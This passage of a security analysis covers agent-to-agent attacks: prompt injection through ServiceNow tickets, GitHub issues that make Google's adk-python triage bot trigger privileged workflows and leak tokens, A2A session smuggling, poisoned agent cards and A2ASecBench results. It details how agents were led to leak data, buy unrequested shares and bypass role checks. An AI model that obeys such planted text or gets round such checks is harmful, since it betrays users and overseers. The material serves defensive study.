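
AppOmni mainly recommends supervised mode for every tool that can send email or read, change or delete records. In this attack, unlike in BodySnatcher, the approval request would go to the real administrator.

Supervision still depends on the administrator noticing that something is wrong. A request to make someone else an administrator would stand out in a task about sorting tickets, but a request to update INC0000002 might not, since the administrator asked the agent to work on that ticket. The administrator could catch the leak only if the confirmation showed the text to be written and made clear that it came from another ticket. AppOmni says supervision would "drastically" reduce the risk but reports no test of it against this attack.

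Requiring approval is less practical for reading than for writing, because an agent that asks before opening each record is of little use. By default, GitLab's *Agent tool governance* lets agents on its software development platform read without asking but requires approval before they write or delete. With the same settings, Costello's agents could have read the closed ticket unnoticed, and the administrator would have had one chance to stop the copy.

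Supervision also depends on someone being there to answer. ServiceNow's customers can set a workflow to start automatically, for instance when a ticket arrives, so there may be no administrator watching the conversation. The customer would have to send the question to an employee and accept the delay.

ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent* explains that administrators choose supervised mode for each tool. But one system setting can override those choices and let the tools run without supervision. It is off by default, and AppOmni advises customers to make sure it stays off.

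### Separate teams

AppOmni also recommends splitting agents into teams that each contain only the agents needed for one task. In the ticket test, this would have separated the categorising agent from the Record Management agent. The planted instructions might still have fooled the categorising agent, but the Orchestrator would have found no agent able to write the stolen text into the attacker's ticket. Unlike supervision and the injection filter, this defence works even if the model is fooled and nobody is watching.

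Customers can limit discovery by choosing which chat assistants may use an agent, as ServiceNow's *Select channels and status for an AI agent* describes, or by switching off the agent's discoverable setting. ServiceNow also documents a property that turns off agent discovery in Virtual Agent altogether, after which the chatbot answers questions without using agents. Each option removes some of the convenience that discovery was meant to provide.

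Putting agents in separate teams does little if a single agent can do everything the attacker wants. Suppose a company's categorising agent records the category it chooses with a general tool that can update any field in a ticket. That agent could read the closed ticket and copy its text without another agent's help. AppOmni acknowledges that separate teams only limit an attacker to what the agents in one team can do. The company would also need a narrower tool that can only set the current ticket's category.

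AppOmni's last recommendation is to monitor agents for actions that do not fit the original task. The ticket attack would leave a fairly clear trace, since a request to categorise one ticket ended with a second agent reading a different ticket. ServiceNow's records of agent tasks and tool use could help an investigator find this. AppOmni (2025) launched AgentGuard to do this monitoring on 19 November, but its research report contains no measurements of the product's detection or false-alarm rates.

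### Could an outsider write the ticket?

Costello's attacker had an account on the instance, so the test shows what a dishonest employee or someone with an ordinary employee's stolen login could do. Unlike BodySnatcher, it does not show an attack by a complete outsider.

However, outsiders can often create tickets without an account. ServiceNow's *Inbound email configuration* lists receiving email as switched on by default, and its *Inbound email actions* says that the platform tries to turn a message into an incident if it carries no marker linking it to an existing record. If the sender matches no known user, the platform processes the message as a "Guest" user, according to ServiceNow's *User impersonations and inbound actions*. A company can prevent this with an address filter or by locking the Guest account, but customer service departments may want to keep the route open, since ServiceNow's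 *Email to case* lets them set up addresses for creating tickets by email.

Other help-desk products offer similar options. Oracle's service software has a setting for handling email from unknown customers. Oracle's *What happens when a customer sends a service email?* explains that one option creates a service request while asking the sender for identification. Web forms more often require a login, but companies can remove it. Atlassian's *Setting up login-free portal access* describes how people without an account can submit requests through a Jira Service Management portal.

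An outsider could therefore plant text where an internal agent will read it, but would have more trouble retrieving the stolen data. Costello's attacker read it by opening their own ticket, which a stranger writing by email could not do. The stranger would need an agent that can send email, as in Costello's further test, or an automatic reply that includes the altered ticket. AppOmni reports no test that began with an outside email, so the full attack is plausible but unproven. A company that accepts tickets from strangers has good reason to keep email-sending tools out of the team of agents that reads them.

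## Google's ADK repository: a public agent that could start a privileged one

A public software project exposes its agents more widely than most help desks do, because it invites strangers to send it text and code. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how anyone with an account on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, could have used one of Google's AI agents to start another with greater permissions. Dan Lisichkin works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI agents, and published his findings on 3 August 2026.

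Google's agents sorted incoming proposals, reviewed code and wrote fixes for adk-python, the project in which Google develops the Python version of its Agent Development Kit (ADK). Other companies use this toolkit to build their own agents, and dev.ua's *Google tools detect first-ever attack by one AI agent on another* puts its downloads at over 90 million. The Hacker News' *Google Deletes 3 ADK AI Workflows After Malicious GitHub Issue* (2026) places the fault in Google's automation, which was separate from the toolkit, and not in the package that developers install. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-344* (2026) describes a separate critical flaw in the package. The danger to users was indirect, since someone who slipped malicious code into the project might have reached every company that installed the next version.

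### Commands in comments

Each GitHub project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue in a public repository to report a problem, or a pull request to propose a code change. The change becomes part of the project only when someone with sufficient rights merges it. At adk-python, a collaborator, someone the project has given extra rights, first looked at each pull request and asked for a reviewer. A member of the project then approved and merged it.

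Projects automate much of this work with workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs in response to events such as a new issue or comment. The script runs on a temporary computer called a runner and needs a token to change anything in the repository. GitHub can generate a token for each job, with only the permissions listed in the workflow's settings. A personal access token, by contrast, belongs to a user's account and lets a program act as that user. It is a static credential, so a thief can keep using it after the job ends.

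Google's workflows used a public agent and privileged ones. The public agent sorted every incoming pull request, regardless of who sent it. Its three tools let it read, label and comment on pull requests. The privileged agents started only when someone posted a comment that began with a certain command. Before starting them, the workflow checked the commenter's role and ignored comments from outsiders.

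This division resembles the split help desk. Because some comments in this repository were commands, the sorting agent's right to comment could give it much more power than was apparent, even though its short list of tools looks like a good example of least privilege.

### A collaborator's account for the public agent

Lisichkin noticed that the sorting agent's comments came from an ordinary user account, adk-bot, not one of the separate identities GitHub provides for bots and apps. Google had made adk-bot a collaborator and given the agent a personal access token for the account. Anything the agent wrote therefore appeared on GitHub as coming from a trusted project participant.

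The role check blocked outsiders but accepted adk-bot, which posted the sorting agent's replies. An outsider could therefore get the command past the check by writing a pull request that caused the sorting agent to begin its reply with it.

The adk-bot account really had posted the comment, whereas in the BodySnatcher attack ServiceNow's platform attached a false name to the request. The ADK workflow authenticated the account correctly, but then treated the account's role as proof that a trusted person wanted the action. That assumption is usually safe for a human collaborator, but not for an account whose comments a language model writes after reading text from strangers.

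Lisichkin argues that each piece of the system was defensible by itself and that the flaw came from combining them. That is true of the three tools and the role check, but less true of adk-bot's collaborator status. The bot didn't need a trusted role to read and comment on pull requests, which strangers do every day. Its status gave it more access than it needed even before anyone connected that status to the privileged workflows.

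### The review workflows

Lisichkin's first report to Google, sent on 2 June 2026, concerned workflows that ran Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, on pull requests. One workflow carried out whatever instruction followed the command, and another reviewed the proposed code. Both could write to issues and pull requests but could not change the project's files. Google had connected their agents to GitHub through an MCP server that offered a limited set of actions.

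He tested the attack in a copy of this set-up, with one of his own accounts standing in for adk-bot. The sorting agent at first ignored his planted text because its standing instructions were to apply the project's contribution rules. It complied after he rewrote the text to look like an ordinary step under those rules. The agent posted the command, which passed the check and started the privileged workflow.

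When asked for its tools, the privileged agent listed one for running commands on the runner. Lisichkin at first thought this was a hallucination. He then rechecked the settings and found that Google had not restricted the agent's built-in tools, so it could run any command. The MCP server's limits therefore gave little protection, because an attacker could make the agent copy the job's token and use it for actions the server did not offer.

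The token had "write" access to issues and pull requests, which allows more than adding new text. According to Lisichkin, an attacker could edit comments by maintainers, the people who run the project. The attacker could also approve changes as GitHub's workflow bot and dismiss requests for human review.

In Lisichkin's scenario for using these rights, the attacker builds a good reputation with genuine contributions, then proposes a change that mixes a real fix with malicious code. After a collaborator asks for a review, the attacker opens another pull request containing the planted text and uses the stolen rights to rewrite the history of the earlier one. The collaborator's comment now appears to ask for an automated review, the bot appears to have approved the code, and the request for a human reviewer is gone. Lisichkin simulated this in his copy, with two accounts standing in for the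 collaborator and the maintainer.

Some of the steps had already happened in Google's own repository. Another researcher had made the sorting agent print a marker text, which shows that planted text could influence the real agent. On another pull request, the workflow bot had approved changes after a collaborator asked it for a review. Lisichkin's evidence does not include a run of the whole chain there, so he inferred from these events that it would have worked.

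The token could not merge the malicious code, so a maintainer still had to do that. Lisichkin did not test whether one would have believed the false history. A maintainer who read the change could have spotted the malicious part, and the collaborator might have noticed a comment they had not written. On a busy project, though, a green approval mark probably makes people read less carefully.

### The issue-fixing workflows

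On the weekend after Lisichkin's initial discovery, Google added more automation to the same repository. The new agent used Antigravity, a Google system for coding agents, and worked in two main stages. When an outsider opened an issue, an analysis workflow ran and posted the agent's assessment as a comment. A fix workflow waited for a command from a trusted person, then had the agent write a correction and open a pull request. The Hacker News found a pull request by the bot dated 4 June, so the automation was in use. Lisichkin reported it to Google the next day.

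The analysis agent also posted its comments as adk-bot. A stranger could therefore write an issue that made the agent post the command for a fix, and that command would pass the fix workflow's role check.

This time the privileged agent could do more damage. Google had tried to limit it to two command-line programs, Git and GitHub's own tool, by checking the beginning of each command and rejecting special characters. But the filter did not cover the agent's ability to write files, and Git can start other programs in normal use. Together these let an attacker run arbitrary code on the runner. The Hacker News confirmed the relevant behaviour against Git's documentation.

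Even with a perfect command filter, an attacker who controlled the agent could have used the permitted programs to act as a collaborator, because those programs already worked with adk-bot's token.

Besides adk-bot's personal access token, the runner held a key for Google's AI services and another for a Google Cloud service account, which is an account that programs use. Lisichkin made a video showing the attack from a malicious issue to the bot's token reaching a server he controlled.

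Lisichkin's report does not make clear whether the video shows Google's real token or a stand-in. The Hacker News asked Pillar about the test environment but had not received an answer when it published. A stand-in seems more likely, because Lisichkin tried to work out the real token's permissions from public clues, and he could have checked them directly if he had held it.

The severity of this flaw depends on what the stolen credentials allowed. The fix workflow's settings declared permission to write to the project's code, but those settings apply only to the token that GitHub generates for a job, and this job used adk-bot's token instead. Lisichkin thinks that adk-bot's token was probably of an older type whose scope may have been narrow, and he says that nobody outside Google can tell whether it allowed changes to the main version of the code. Yet in his timeline entry for 2 July, he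 writes that the token "remained broadly scoped". He gives no evidence for this, and it is hard to reconcile with his caution elsewhere.

Google told Lisichkin that the Cloud key's account had access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models, in a project set aside for managing GitHub. Google did not disclose any wider permissions. *A WIF of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) shows why such details matter by describing how a public issue on another Google repository could lead to access to a Google Cloud project.

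### A command that no stranger can cause

Pillar recommends starting a privileged workflow only on a signal that untrusted text cannot produce. A comment from a trusted account fails this test if an agent uses that account. Requiring a label instead of a comment would not have helped at adk-python, because the sorting agent could also add labels. Google could have kept the comment trigger but accepted comments only from a list of named people that excluded adk-bot.

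A separate bot account without a trusted role would have had much the same effect. An expert quoted by dev.ua says it would have prevented most of the attack. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) reports that Google now advises customers to give each agent its own service account.

Neither measure makes the fix workflow safe. Its agent read the issue's title, description and comments to write the correction, and a stranger could have written all of them. If a maintainer found a bug report plausible and asked the agent to fix the bug, the agent would still read any instructions the stranger had planted in the issue, and it would have the same tools and credentials. The role check controls who may start the agent, as the access lists on ServiceNow's agents do, but it doesn't control whose text the agent reads.

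This route would have been slower and less certain for an attacker, who would have had to write an issue that interested a maintainer. It would also have stayed open if Google had fixed only the problem with adk-bot's identity. Google instead deleted the workflows because, according to its note on the change, they processed untrusted issues and pull requests with broad repository credentials, a problem common to both routes.

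### Google's response

The two reports went through Google's reward programme for flaws in open-source software separately, and with different results:

| Date in 2026 | Review workflows | Issue-fixing workflows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Lisichkin reports the flaw | |
| 3 June | He sends a video and an attack scenario, and Google accepts the report | |
| 5 June | | Lisichkin reports the flaw, and Google accepts the report |
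| 8 June | | He sends a video and an attack scenario |
| 9 June | | Date on Google's patch removing the workflows |
| 2 July | | Lisichkin confirms that the workflows are gone |
| 9 July | Google declines to pay, gives him public credit and says it has hardened the repository | |
| 16 July | | Google tells him that it sees a reduced security impact |
| 21 July | | Google confirms the fix |

Google argued that a bot's approval in the review workflows did not merge anything automatically, so a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious code. The programme does not pay for attacks that depend on deceiving a person in this way. That exclusion reflects the programme's rules, and Google's changes to the repository, which Lisichkin does not list, suggest that it did not consider the design sound.

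Google said of the issue-fixing workflows that it also imports and reviews outside code internally before adding it to its code base. If this step works as Google says, a stolen token would not have been enough to put malicious code into the toolkit, but nobody outside Google has published a test of it. The step protects only the code, so it would not have stopped a thief from using the Cloud key on Vertex AI, or from posting and editing as adk-bot.

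Lisichkin was still waiting for a decision on payment for this second finding when he published. Dev.ua reports that Google refused a reward but does not distinguish between the two findings, so readers could think the refusal also covered the credential theft.

Lisichkin credits human safeguards, such as required reviews, with keeping the repository from being compromised. This puts him closer to Google's position than one would expect from his opening summary, which describes a path towards a "potential software supply chain compromise".

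The Hacker News independently checked the repository on 4 August and found none of the three deleted workflow files, the third of which had analysed pull requests. It also found no evidence that attackers had used the flaws or tampered with a release of the toolkit. Lisichkin gave Google a log of other people's injection attempts across the repository, but he does not say that any of them reached a privileged workflow.

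OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, nevertheless classes the case as an incident and says the harm was "not merely potential". An AI system wrote that assessment, and the known facts do not support it. The case is better described as a hazard that researchers found and Google removed.

### TrustIssues, an attack with one agent

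A few weeks earlier, Pillar had found a simpler version of the problem in the Gemini CLI repository. Lisichkin (2026) calls it TrustIssues in *My Agentic Trust Issues*. An agent there read and labelled every new issue, with all its tool calls approved automatically. Google had deliberately kept the job's token out of the agent's settings, but an earlier step in the workflow had saved a copy in a file that the agent could read. A stranger could plant text in an issue that made the agent send out the token, then use the token to start an ordinary test workflow that had permission to change the project's code. Lisichkin demonstrated the theft of secrets live on another Google repository, draco, where the agent published an API key and other credentials in a public issue. Pillar blanked the issue immediately. He demonstrated the full path to changing the code only in a copy where he had also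 relaxed the agent's standing instructions, so that test does not show how well the original instructions would have protected against the attack. Pillar reported the flaw on 16 April 2026 and says that at least eight other Google repositories used the same workflow, a count that SecurityWeek attributes to the firm. Google published a fix on 24 April. Its advisory, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208 · Github Actions · @Google/Gemini-Cli+1* (2026), credits Lisichkin and a researcher from another firm, Novee Security.

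### Was it the first case of its kind?

Pillar calls adk-python "the first practical, real-world case of agent-to-agent exploitation" in a production system. Dev.ua's headline calls it the first attack by one AI agent on another, which is wrong if "attack" implies an attacker, because this case had none.

AppOmni had published its ServiceNow ticket test nine months earlier. In that test, one agent enlisted another, so if that counts as agent-to-agent exploitation, Pillar's case was not the first.

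AppOmni set up its own agents for the test, whereas Google was running the agents at adk-python and anyone on GitHub could reach them. Pillar could point to this difference, but it is smaller than the phrase "real-world" implies, because Lisichkin also demonstrated the review attack in a copy. In Google's own repository, he found a vulnerable arrangement and signs that its separate parts behaved as the attack required. AppOmni had not shown such an arrangement at any particular company.

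In another near-precedent, involving Google's AI platform, Fadilpašić (2026) reported on 13 July in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that a single edit permission could be enough to create a rogue agent, and that one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the same project. The article appeared after Lisichkin had reported his findings to Google but before Pillar's publication. That attacker also had to have a permission already, while an outsider at adk-python did not.

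Any claim that this attack was the first of its kind also depends on how thoroughly people have looked for earlier ones. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents in realistic settings, notes that agents already interact widely, but that evidence about their failures in practice is limited. It gives the example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks. With so many agents reading one another's posts, earlier cases may well have gone unrecorded. Pillar sells a product for finding agents in workflows like Google's, so it has an interest in presenting the attack as new, and its report does not survey earlier cases.

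Adk-python may be the first published case in which an outsider could use a company's public agent to start a more privileged agent in a live code repository. The review workflows fit this description well because the attacker needed the second agent to get the job's token, which the sorting agent's three tools would not have provided.

In the issue-fixing workflows, an attacker may not have needed the second agent. Google ran the analysis and fix workflows from the same script and gave both of them adk-bot's token and the Cloud key. If the analysis agent also had the same tools and weak filter as the fix agent, a stranger could have stolen the credentials from it directly. Lisichkin does not say whether he tried this.

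## The A2A protocol: what it secures and what tests have broken

The A2A protocol was designed to let agents work together, unlike the comments in Google's adk-python repository. It has defined places for a login, a task and a result. But it leaves many security decisions to the companies that use it, and researchers have shown that one agent can mislead or misuse another over an ordinary A2A connection.

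In A2A, the agent that assigns a task is called the client, and the agent that carries it out is called the server, or remote agent. Either can belong to an attacker. A hostile client contacts a company's agent from outside, as a stranger would call a public API. A hostile remote agent doesn't need to break in, because the company's agent contacts it and reads its replies. Most of the published tests concern hostile remote agents.

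### One exchange, step by step

Suppose Ana has changed her surname, and the help-desk agent asks the payroll provider's agent to confirm the new name before it updates her login. The help-desk agent is the client here. The rules come from the A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, now in its 1.0 series, which distinguishes between what an implementer must, should and may do:

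| Step | Required | Recommended or optional | Left to the implementer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the agent card | The card gives the agent's name, version, address and skills | Login requirements, a signature, and a check of any signature | Whether to accept unsigned cards |
| Choose an agent | No rule for the choice | A check that the agent supports the functions needed | Where to look for agents and how to compare them |
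| Log in | Encryption in production, and a credential check on every request | A check of the server's certificate | The type of credential and how the client gets it |
| Send the task | An authorization check on every request, and validation of the input | Separate access requirements for each skill | The rules that decide who may do what |
| Continue the session | Matching task and conversation numbers | A pause to ask for information or authorization | Which questions the client answers |
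| Receive the result | A check that the caller may see the task | Delivery as an "artifact", such as a document | How far the client trusts the content |

A signature on the card lets the client detect changes to it. The payroll provider converts the card to a standard form, so that spacing and the order of entries don't affect the result, and signs it with a private key. The help-desk agent's software converts its copy in the same way and checks the signature with the matching public key. If someone has replaced the address in the card, the check fails. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for the Agentic AI Foundation, Ghumare (2026) puts this check ahead of any other security work, because a client that uses an unverified card is in effect using an address chosen by a stranger.

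According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a signature lets the client confirm that a card came from the domain it names. It doesn't show that the domain's owner is honest, because an attacker can register a domain and publish a correctly signed card there. Ghumare therefore tells builders to decide separately which organisations they will give work to.

A2A has no standard directory of agents and no fixed vocabulary for their skills, so the client needs its own routing table or a language model to match a task to an agent. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* points out that if a model chooses purely from the cards, a rogue agent can win the task by lying about its abilities. A company with only one payroll provider can avoid this by putting the provider's address in the help-desk agent's settings.

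A2A clients obtain their credentials outside the protocol, as they did in Google's 2025 version. The accepted types range from a plain API key to short-lived tokens and certificates on both sides. A company can therefore use a static credential and still comply, though the specification recommends changing credentials periodically. A server must authenticate callers according to the requirements it has declared, but declaring them in its card is optional, so it is unclear what a server that declares none has to check. Even sound authentication protects only the address where it is applied, as the BodySnatcher flaw showed.

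After the login, the payroll agent must check whether the caller may do what it asks, but each agent's owner writes the rules for that check. Even a poor rule, such as letting every partner read every employee's record, would count as an authorization model. Version 1.0 lets a card set separate requirements for each skill, so confirming a name could require fewer rights than changing a bank account. The specification is stricter about existing tasks. The server must verify that a caller has access to a task before returning it, and must not reveal the task's existence to callers without access.

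Even with these checks, the payroll agent cannot verify that the request came from Ana. A2A labels every message from a client as coming from the "user", whether a person or a program wrote it. The help-desk agent can put Ana's name in an optional field, but the payroll agent then has to rely on the help-desk agent's claim.

If the payroll agent needs more information, it can pause the task and ask the client for it. The client answers in a new message with the same task ID. The specification's rules for these exchanges cover IDs and task states but don't limit what the remote agent may ask.

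An agent can also pause because it needs a credential or a person's approval. If its client is working for another agent, the client can pass the request up the chain. Ghumare describes two safeguards. The credential should travel outside the chain, because otherwise every agent along the way could read it. The pause also grants no permission by itself, so an agent must not assume that a credential given for one step covers later messages in the same task.

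The result comes back as an artifact, which can contain planted instructions just as a ticket can.

### Session smuggling

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used the pause for questions to attack a client. It built the client, a financial assistant that could see a user's portfolio and buy shares, and the attacker's agent, a research assistant that supplied market news.

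In one demonstration, a user looked up their portfolio and then asked for news about the AI market. The financial assistant passed the news request to the research assistant, which replied with a series of questions that looked like requests for clarification. The financial assistant answered them. Its log has 17 entries between the original request and the final answer. By the end, it had revealed its standing instructions, a description of its tools and its whole conversation with the user.

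In the other demonstration, the research assistant added supposed processing requirements to its work on the news, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, from public information or the earlier leak. The user would normally have seen only the news summary. Unit 42 saw the exchange between the agents because it used a developer interface.

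Unit 42 calls the technique agent session smuggling. Unlike the planted ticket in the ServiceNow test, which holds fixed text and fails if the agent ignores it, a hostile agent can react to the client's replies. It can start with harmless questions, see what the client reveals and rephrase a request that the client refuses. Unit 42 shows the log of one run for each attack and gives no success rate, so the demonstrations establish that the attack can work but not how often.

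The financial assistant's design made both attacks possible. It had access to the user's chat history and a tool for buying shares while it talked to an outsider, although a request for market news requires neither. A separate component with access only to the news request could have handled the conversation. The research assistant could still have sent false news, but it could not have obtained the portfolio or bought anything directly.

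Unit 42 mainly recommends requiring human approval for sensitive actions, through a channel the model cannot influence, such as a notification on the user's phone. This requirement would probably have stopped the share purchase, since the user had only asked for news. It would not have stopped the leak unless the company also treated answering a partner's question as a sensitive action, and a user who had to approve every answer would soon stop reading the answers.

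Unit 42 also recommends comparing each message from the remote agent with the user's original request and ending the session if it strays. If the user asked for news, an order to buy shares is easy to recognise as off-topic, but a question about which companies the user holds is harder to judge, because a good research assistant might ask it to select the news. Unit 42 advertises Palo Alto products alongside this defence but reports no test of either.

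### A poisoned agent card

A hostile remote agent can also attack before it receives a task. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a simulated hotel booking in which a user sends a host agent their name, travel dates and payment card details. The host agent is the client, and its model decides which remote agent should make the booking. The host has already fetched all its remote agents' Agent Cards. The attacker controls one of those agents and has written instructions into its card's description.

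When the user's booking request arrives, the host puts it into the model's input along with all the stored agent cards and the list of the host's own tools. The model follows the planted instructions and has the host send the full booking, including the payment details, to an address outside the booking process. It then passes the task to the hotel agent as usual. Keysight's recordings of the network traffic show the data leaving. The company does not name the model or say how many attempts it made. It also sells the attack as part of its testing product, CyPerf.

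The attacker may have gained little in this scenario, because the poisoned card belonged to the hotel agent, which would have received at least part of the booking anyway. It is more worrying that the host gave its model every stored card for every request, so a card from a weather service could redirect a hotel booking even if the host never gave that service any work. Keysight does not report a test of this, but the planted text would reach the model in the same way.

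A signature would not have helped, because the attacker wrote the card and could have signed it. The host's owner could have fixed two other weaknesses. The host copied free text from strangers into the model's planning input, when it could have supplied only the names of approved agents and descriptions written by the owner's staff. It also gave the model a tool that could send data to any address. A list of permitted addresses, enforced outside the model, would have blocked the transfer even after the model followed the card's instructions. The host also had a tool for running code, so a poisoned card might have done more than steal a booking.

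### Six attacks on the official samples

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these tests that reports success rates. The researchers, from universities in the United States and Singapore, presented it at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They adapted the A2A project's official sample code for travel, healthcare and finance. In that code, a host agent passes a user's requests to three remote agents. All four agents ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers then repeated four of the attacks with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filter, screening the user's messages as they entered the system.

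| Attack | Who attacks whom | What counted as success | Success rate | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike cards | Hostile remote agents against the client | The client fails to identify the genuine card | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Hidden abilities | Hostile remote agent against the client | The system does not notice the hidden functions | 100% | Not tested |
| Half-open tasks | Hostile user against the agents | Tasks waiting for input block the service | 100% | 85–91% |
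| Circular tasks | Hostile user against the agents | The agents pass work in a circle until time runs out | 100% | 66–73% |
| Forged file address | Hostile user against a remote agent | The agent fetches an internal file and returns a marker text from it | 100% | 23–48% |
| Script in the result | Hostile remote agent against the user | A document with a test script reaches the client | 100% | 91–94% |

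The paper's main text gives rates without the number of trials behind them. The rates also measure quite different things, so even the 100 per cent figures are not directly comparable.

In the test of lookalike cards, the researchers showed each model one genuine card and ten slightly altered copies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4 failed about 82 per cent of the time on average, only a little better than the 91 per cent expected from random guessing. Grok 4 did best. The result is evidence that models cannot reliably recognise a genuine agent from its description. It is less relevant to a client that checks signatures against a list of known partners, because such a client doesn't have to judge the wording.

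The outcome of the test of hidden abilities was almost certain, because a client that looks only at the card cannot discover functions the card leaves out. The damage is the more informative finding. With one such agent in the system, the score on ordinary tasks fell by about 20 per cent in travel, 32 per cent in healthcare and 22 per cent in finance.

The researchers counted the script attack as a success when the document reached the client. Whether the script then runs depends on the program that displays the document, and web developers have long had ways to stop such scripts. The high success rate shows that no agent along the way removed the script.

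The forged file address attack is the closest to a stranger hijacking an internal agent. A2A lets a client send a file by giving its address. The attacker gives an address inside the remote agent's network that the agent can reach but the attacker cannot. The agent fetches the file and includes its content in the reply. Li and colleagues call this a confused deputy, with the host agent forwarding the request. The filter worked best against this attack, presumably because an internal address is easy to recognise in a message. The current specification requires implementations to check file addresses for this reason, so an agent that follows it should refuse the request.

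A hostile user can also send the half-open and circular tasks, but these only stop the service from working and give the attacker none of the agent's rights. The forged file address is therefore the only attack that Unit 42, Keysight, and Li and colleagues tried in which a caller made an agent use its access for the caller's benefit. A2A tests so far provide much more evidence about the risk of calling an untrustworthy agent than about the risk of accepting calls from one.

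### Is the protocol at fault?

Li and colleagues describe the security of these systems as "primarily a protocol-semantics problem". They want a hardened version of A2A with cards that clients can verify, identities backed by a registry, and proof that an agent's real abilities match its card. They compare this to the change from HTTP to HTTPS, which added encryption and server certificates to the web. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* calls for clearly defined and enforced authentication and authorization, and for automated checks of agent metadata. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ranked forged cards and weak server identity as the top risks in the layer where agents interact, according to Ghumare's summary of its threat analysis.

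The A2A specification treats agents as standard business applications and relies on existing web login systems. This makes practical sense because a company that uses A2A usually has a login service that removes departing employees, limits the life of tokens and records who signed in. A separate identity system inside A2A would have to duplicate these functions, and administrators could misconfigure it too. A protocol also cannot determine whether a particular partner should see salaries, because that depends on the contract between the two companies.

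Unit 42 partly shares this position, despite its alarming demonstrations. It says its research reveals no vulnerability in A2A, and that the attack would work over any protocol that lets agents hold a conversation and trust each other. Li and colleagues' results support this. They tried the same patterns on systems built with LangGraph, a toolkit for agents within one application, and with ANP, another protocol for connecting agents. Every pattern they could transfer succeeded 98 or 100 per cent of the time. They take this as a sign that their findings matter beyond A2A. It also means that changing A2A alone would leave the same weakness in other systems, and that the cause lies partly in how developers build agents.

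In these tests, mandatory signatures would have helped against the lookalike cards, provided that the client knew which signers to accept. They would have made no difference in the cases of the research assistant, the poisoned hotel card or the agent with hidden abilities, because the attacker could have signed their own card each time. Unit 42 concedes that signed cards cannot protect against a trusted agent that has been subverted. HTTPS has the same limit, since a phishing site can also have a valid certificate and an encrypted connection.

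Proof of an agent's abilities would give more assurance, but it is much harder to supply. A card could list every tool the agent has, and a trusted party could confirm the list. But the research assistant in Unit 42's test needed no hidden tool, because it worked by asking questions, which any research assistant may do.

Some changes to the protocol look more useful. Li and colleagues mention that Louck and colleagues (2025) propose explicit consent, short-lived tokens with narrow rights, and a direct path for sensitive data from the user to the service that needs it. In Keysight's hotel example, such a path would have kept the payment details away from the host agent, so the poisoned card could not have made the host send them out. The protocol could also require every card to declare login requirements, which would remove the uncertainty about servers that declare none.

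The critics are therefore right that A2A permits weak set-ups, although strong login systems already exist, as its defenders say. With the usual versions of those systems, the payroll agent does not receive the information that the help-desk agent is acting for Ana, and only to confirm a surname. Designs for delegated rights are meant to provide this information, and A2A allows them but does not require any.

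### From sample code to production

None of the three tests examined a system that a company was using. Unit 42 and Keysight built their own agents, and Li and colleagues adapted samples written to teach developers the protocol. Sample code leaves out much that a real service needs. For example, the default task store keeps tasks only in memory and loses them at a restart, which Ghumare calls right for a sample and wrong for anything a customer touches. Limits on unfinished tasks and checks on file addresses could be missing from the samples for the same reason. The 100 per cent success rate on the samples shows that neither the protocol nor the sample code blocks the attack by itself, so a company has to add its own defence. It does not show how many production systems are vulnerable.

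The age of the tests matters more for some attacks than for others. Unit 42's *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025), the Japanese edition of its report, went online on 31 October 2025, and Li and colleagues used samples from September 2025. Version 1.0 of the specification followed around March 2026. It defined how to produce and check card signatures, which makes verification easier, but verification is still optional. Newer models have also replaced those that Li and colleagues used. A current model might more often see through the research assistant's questions or recognise an instruction in a hotel's description, but we would need a new test to confirm this. A better model alone would not expose an agent's hidden abilities, because the client receives no information about them.

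The tests also began with the hostile agents already connected to the victim, which a real attacker would have to achieve. Unit 42 considers this barrier low, since an attacker "needs only to convince a victim agent to connect to a malicious peer". That may be easy where an agent picks its own helpers from an open directory, but it is much harder where staff approve each partner and enter its address by hand. Unit 42 has not seen the attack outside its own tests, and it rates the risk as lower where one administrator controls all the agents.

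A list of approved agents does not stop an attacker from taking over a partner's agent later, or a partner from changing what its agent does without changing its address. Unit 42 includes both a changed agent card and changed behaviour among the risks of A2A. A client can detect a new card by comparing it with the approved version, and it can refuse to continue until someone has reviewed the difference. It cannot detect a change in behaviour that leaves the card the same, so the damage a corrupted partner can do depends on the client agent's permissions.

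A company that already uses A2A can test its own set-up without waiting for better evidence. Li and colleagues designed their benchmark so that a language model can generate new test cases from descriptions of an attack and a business process. A simpler test is to connect a copy of the company's agent to a remote agent that the company controls, and have the remote agent ask for information that the task does not require. If the company's agent hands over its instructions or a customer's record, an approved partner could obtain them too.

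## Salesloft Drift: theft of a chat agent's access tokens

A partner that holds access tokens for a company's systems can also expose the company, even if it never sends a message to the company's agent. In August 2025, attackers copied customer records from a large number of companies using tokens that belonged to Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors.

Drift is a product of Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, a cloud service where companies keep customer records and support cases. The attackers stole the access tokens for these connections and used them from their own computers. Drift's language model played no part in the theft, and the attackers did not need to manipulate it because the tokens gave them direct access to Salesforce.

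### From a GitHub account to customers' records

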